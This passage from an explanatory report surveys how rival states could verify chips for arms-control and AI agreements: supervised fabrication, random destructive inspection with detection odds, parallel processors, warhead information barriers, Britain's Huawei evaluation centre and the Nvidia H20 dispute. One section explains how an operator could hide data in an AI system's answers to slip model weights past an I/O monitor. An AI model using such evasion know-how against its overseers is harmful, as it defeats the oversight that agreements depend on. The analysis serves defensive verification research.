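- The factory's machines would make only the agreed design unless a representative of an international body authorised another.
- Each bloc would have someone on site at all times, along with security cameras.
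- A separate organisation would test every chip, and chips from each production line would go to test sites at random.
- Inspectors would test about one finished device in 1,000 much more thoroughly and compare detailed images of its chip with the design.
- Each customer would receive a random selection of devices.

An attacker would have to alter the chips in front of the overseers, steer them to a compromised test site, and hope that the final sample missed the altered chips. Aarne and Petrie think that this would be "extremely difficult" and that even an imperfect version of the scheme would make other attacks more attractive. That seems plausible, but nobody has tried the scheme with chips.

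The third requirement is the main difficulty, because a leading foundry would have to let a rival state's staff watch its secret process every day. An old production line involves fewer trade secrets and could probably make a simple warhead monitor, but a guarantee processor may need a newer line because it has to keep up with an AI chip's data traffic.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available checks and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends using several together.

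### Random selection and destructive inspection

Destructive inspection of a random sample comes closest to meeting all three requirements. The factory makes more chips than the parties need and puts the whole batch into joint storage. The parties choose which chips to inspect only after that, so the factory can't prepare good ones for inspection. Each side takes its sample to its own laboratory, and the chips destroyed there have never processed secret data. The remaining chips stay under both sides' seals until they go into devices.

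Neither side should control the choice of sample, so they can use a coin-flip protocol. Each side commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the two numbers combined determine the sample. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other can't steer the result.

In the laboratory, engineers delayer the chip, removing one layer at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues divide the comparison into two steps. The engineers first check that the photographs match the agreed layout, and then that the layout matches the agreed netlist. If a rival designed the chip, the engineers also have to check the netlist itself for backdoors. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory can save time by working on several chips in parallel or examining only the parts that matter for security.

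The chance of detecting an alteration depends on three numbers. Let $f$ be the share of chips that someone has altered, $d$ the chance that an inspection recognises an altered chip, and $n$ the number of chips inspected. Each inspection exposes the alteration with probability $fd$. For a large batch, the chance that at least one does so is

$$P = 1 - (1 - fd)^n$$

| Chips altered | Chips inspected | Chance that an inspection recognises an altered chip | Chance of detection |
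|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 100% | 95% |
| 5% | 60 | 50% | 78% |
| 5% | 120 | 50% | 95% |
| 1% | 60 | 100% | 45% |
| 1% | 300 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 100% | 6% |

If an inspection misses half of the altered chips, inspecting twice as many can make up for it. The number of chips to inspect hardly depends on the size of the batch, as long as the batch is much larger than the sample, so inspection uses only a small share of a large order. But the parties to a treaty that needs only 20 monitors might have to destroy several times as many chips as they use.

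Sampling is weak against an attacker who needs very few altered chips. At Aarne and Petrie's rate of one in 1,000, inspectors have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one altered device if a batch contains 1,000 of them. The chance falls to about 10 percent with 100 altered devices and 0.1 percent with one. They note that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful AI model. Random distribution then becomes the more important protection, because the attacker can't choose who receives the altered device. It helps less if the attacker is also a large customer.

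If someone has altered the mask, $f$ is 100 percent, and one reliable inspection would find the change. Repeating a less reliable inspection adds little, because inspections of identical chips are not really independent. If they were, five inspections that each had a 50 percent chance of finding the change would together have a 97 percent chance. But an inspector whose images can't distinguish lookalike cells, like those in the backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues built, will miss them in every chip. To find a change in the mask, the parties need better or more varied instruments rather than a larger sample.

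### Parallel production

Rivals who can't agree on a factory could each make their own chip, as in the systems that compare results or share a key. Aarne and Petrie apply this to the guarantee processor. All data would pass through two processors built to the same specification, one made by each bloc, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding.

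The part that compares the outputs still needs protection from both sides. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc. Duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent to 10 percent of the AI chip's price, which they consider tolerable. They leave the technical details of combining the processors to later work.

Another option is for each bloc to make the enclosures for the other's AI chips, so that each has a reason to make them hard to open. This wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could build in a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

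With two processors, each side's data would still pass through a chip that its rival made. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI data centres that addresses this problem. The inspector's chip computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. Only the hashes go to the inspector, who can later challenge the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility.

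A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the operator a copy of whatever the inspector's chip sends, so the operator can confirm that the chip sends only correct hashes. The inspector's chip could still signal by varying the time between hashes. To prevent this, the hashes pass through one of the operator's chips, which releases them on a fixed schedule. A second splitter lets the inspector confirm that the operator's chip hasn't changed the hashes. Each side has to trust its own chips and the physics of the splitters, but not the other side's chips.

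The device does not exist yet, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Its largest known weakness is that the operator could hide data in the AI system's answers. At about 0.1 bits per token, a data centre with 200,000 AI chips could leak 40 megabits per second in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the AI's answers exactly reproducible would remove most of this weakness. The scheme also needs someone to check the building for other connections, such as a hidden radio.

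### Thirty years of warhead inspection equipment

Arms-control researchers have worked on this problem since the late 1980s. Their usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes secret measurements and shows only whether the object passed. Kütt and Glaser reviewed the main prototypes. One, built for a joint initiative of the US, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, used five computers, and a successor ran a version of Windows XP. Most of the prototypes contained complex or proprietary parts, and nobody could convincingly show that these parts had no hidden switches. After almost 30 years, no design had won wide acceptance.

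Britain and Norway came closer to a shared procedure. In a paper published by the United Nations (2010), they say they began developing a simple, fairly cheap barrier together in 2007. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so Britain could not let Norwegian inspectors learn anything about weapon design. Britain and Norway also rehearsed inspections between two invented countries. According to the UK government (2012), a joint team planned the exercises, and those of 2008 and 2009 used radioactive cobalt-60 in place of a weapon.

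Slides on the 2010 exercise from the UK government (2012) describe a compromise in which the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection. This is a useful precedent for sampling chips. However, the two countries are allies and their prototype used a commercial microcontroller, so the exercise tested the procedure better than it tested the chip.

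Even allies can disagree over such checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which the two teams' different expectations caused confusion and friction. The monitoring team had not expected to have to justify its authentication tasks. An inspector may have good reason not to explain a test, since that could tell a cheat what to avoid, but a host who gets no explanation may suspect spying. The parties would do better to agree on the tests in advance.

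### Chips from before the dispute

Kütt and Glaser proposed inspecting warheads with a chip so old that nobody designing or making it could have known to sabotage it for that purpose. They built an information barrier using an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor is a 1970s design with 4,237 transistors. The processor is also simple enough to understand completely, and hobbyists have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs.

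The device counts gamma rays at different energies and compares the pattern with one from a reference object. At the count rate expected in a real inspection, this would take two to three minutes. In 150 measurements each of a cobalt-60 source and the same source with a little caesium-137 added, it clearly distinguished the two. The program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for a person to read in full. The test used weak laboratory sources, so it showed that the computer is powerful enough, but not that a nuclear state would allow it near a warhead.

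The parties would still have to confirm that each chip is genuine, because a cheat could put a modern chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser planned to look at ways of doing this with X-ray microscopy or by establishing a component's age. A company still makes the 6502, but newly made chips would lack the advantage of age. The approach also works only for simple tasks, because a chip that runs at one megahertz could not follow the traffic of an AI data centre.

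### Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei

The British government has also tried checking a foreign supplier's equipment in a laboratory that the supplier owned. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England, examined the Chinese company's products for British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre indirectly, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2021 *Annual Report*, and the board reported on the centre's work to the government.

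The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated", but the *2018 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance". Commsrisk reports that one reason was that the software in British networks might differ from the software the centre had examined. Britain wanted the centre to compile the source code itself and show that the result matched the installed product.

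The centre's ownership seems to have been a smaller problem. Ernst & Young later audited its independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The experts also publicly reported serious defects. Li and Soo write that the board's 2019 report did not attribute these to interference by the Chinese state. In 2021, Total Telecom reported that the board had seen "no overall improvement" in Huawei's software engineering over three years.

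Britain's experience suggests that access to a design is not enough if nobody can connect it to the product. Making that connection is even harder for chips, because an engineer can compile software again and compare every copy, but has to destroy a chip to compare it fully with its layout. The centre also did its checks for only one side, whereas a treaty device has to satisfy both, so neither can simply refuse to buy it.

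### Who would make the chips for an AI agreement

Governments might one day agree to limit advanced AI, for example by banning very large training runs without safety tests. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, say that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether states can verify them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that there may be no organisation that every party would trust with a detailed view of its AI work. Most plans therefore rely partly on hardware.

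Many of these plans deal with counting chips, which is easier than checking their circuits because an inspector does not need to know whether the chips contain a trojan. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production and three include inspecting chip factories, to keep new chips out of secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also recommends tracking chips, because the narrow supply chain is easier to secure.

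Baker and colleagues argue that small, separate monitoring devices are easier to secure than the AI chips themselves. The parties could agree on a simple, public design, watch the devices being made and take apart a random sample. An inspecting state could also buy its own equipment from suppliers it trusts, or run the same calculation on chips from several suppliers. Replacing insecure AI chips would be far more expensive. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million data centre processors in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

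People disagree about how soon any of this could work. Optimists point out that leading AI chips already have confidential computing, a feature that keeps data secret while the chip processes it. Lawfare calls this "probably enough to get us started with verification". Aarne and Petrie also think states could set up a basic flexHEG system fairly quickly and make it very secure over time.

Sceptics point out that such features have been broken before. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and they doubt that the current or next generation of AI chips will be robust. They expect states to be able to get round the technical methods until much more research is done. Three of their six proposed layers of verification instead rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. These could start sooner,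 but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

Both groups may be right, but about different agreements. Existing features might be good enough for a modest first agreement, where cheating would gain a state little. States would need much stronger evidence before relying on a chip for their security, because a rival would then have a strong reason to attack it.

Some researchers would rather do without a shared chip. Cankaya and colleagues chose their design because mutual trust in a single component is so hard to establish, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also aims to avoid the need for such a component. Others are still working on common hardware, including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's laboratory, which expected to release its first design profile in late 2026.

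### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

A dispute in 2025 showed that one state can see a chip feature as a weapon even if another sees it as a safeguard. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. The regulator also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

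Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that Nvidia denied its chips have backdoors or let anyone access or control them remotely. It also notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Neither side appears to have published evidence that an outsider could check, so the dispute does not show that the H20 had a backdoor.

China's suspicion had some basis in US policy, whatever the chip contained. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to verify a chip's location, and in March 2026 a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites both events. Aarne and Petrie also suggest location checks, as part of an international agreement. The two kinds of check could be almost identical technically, but under an agreement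 both sides would know what the chip reports and to whom.

Chinese laboratories can buy as many H20s as they like to take apart, if the chips are on sale. The obstacle is that they have no trusted layout to compare the chips with, so they would have to work out the purpose of billions of transistors on their own. Nvidia could give them the layout, but that would reveal its design to the country where its competitors are trying to replace its chips, and the US government would probably not allow it.
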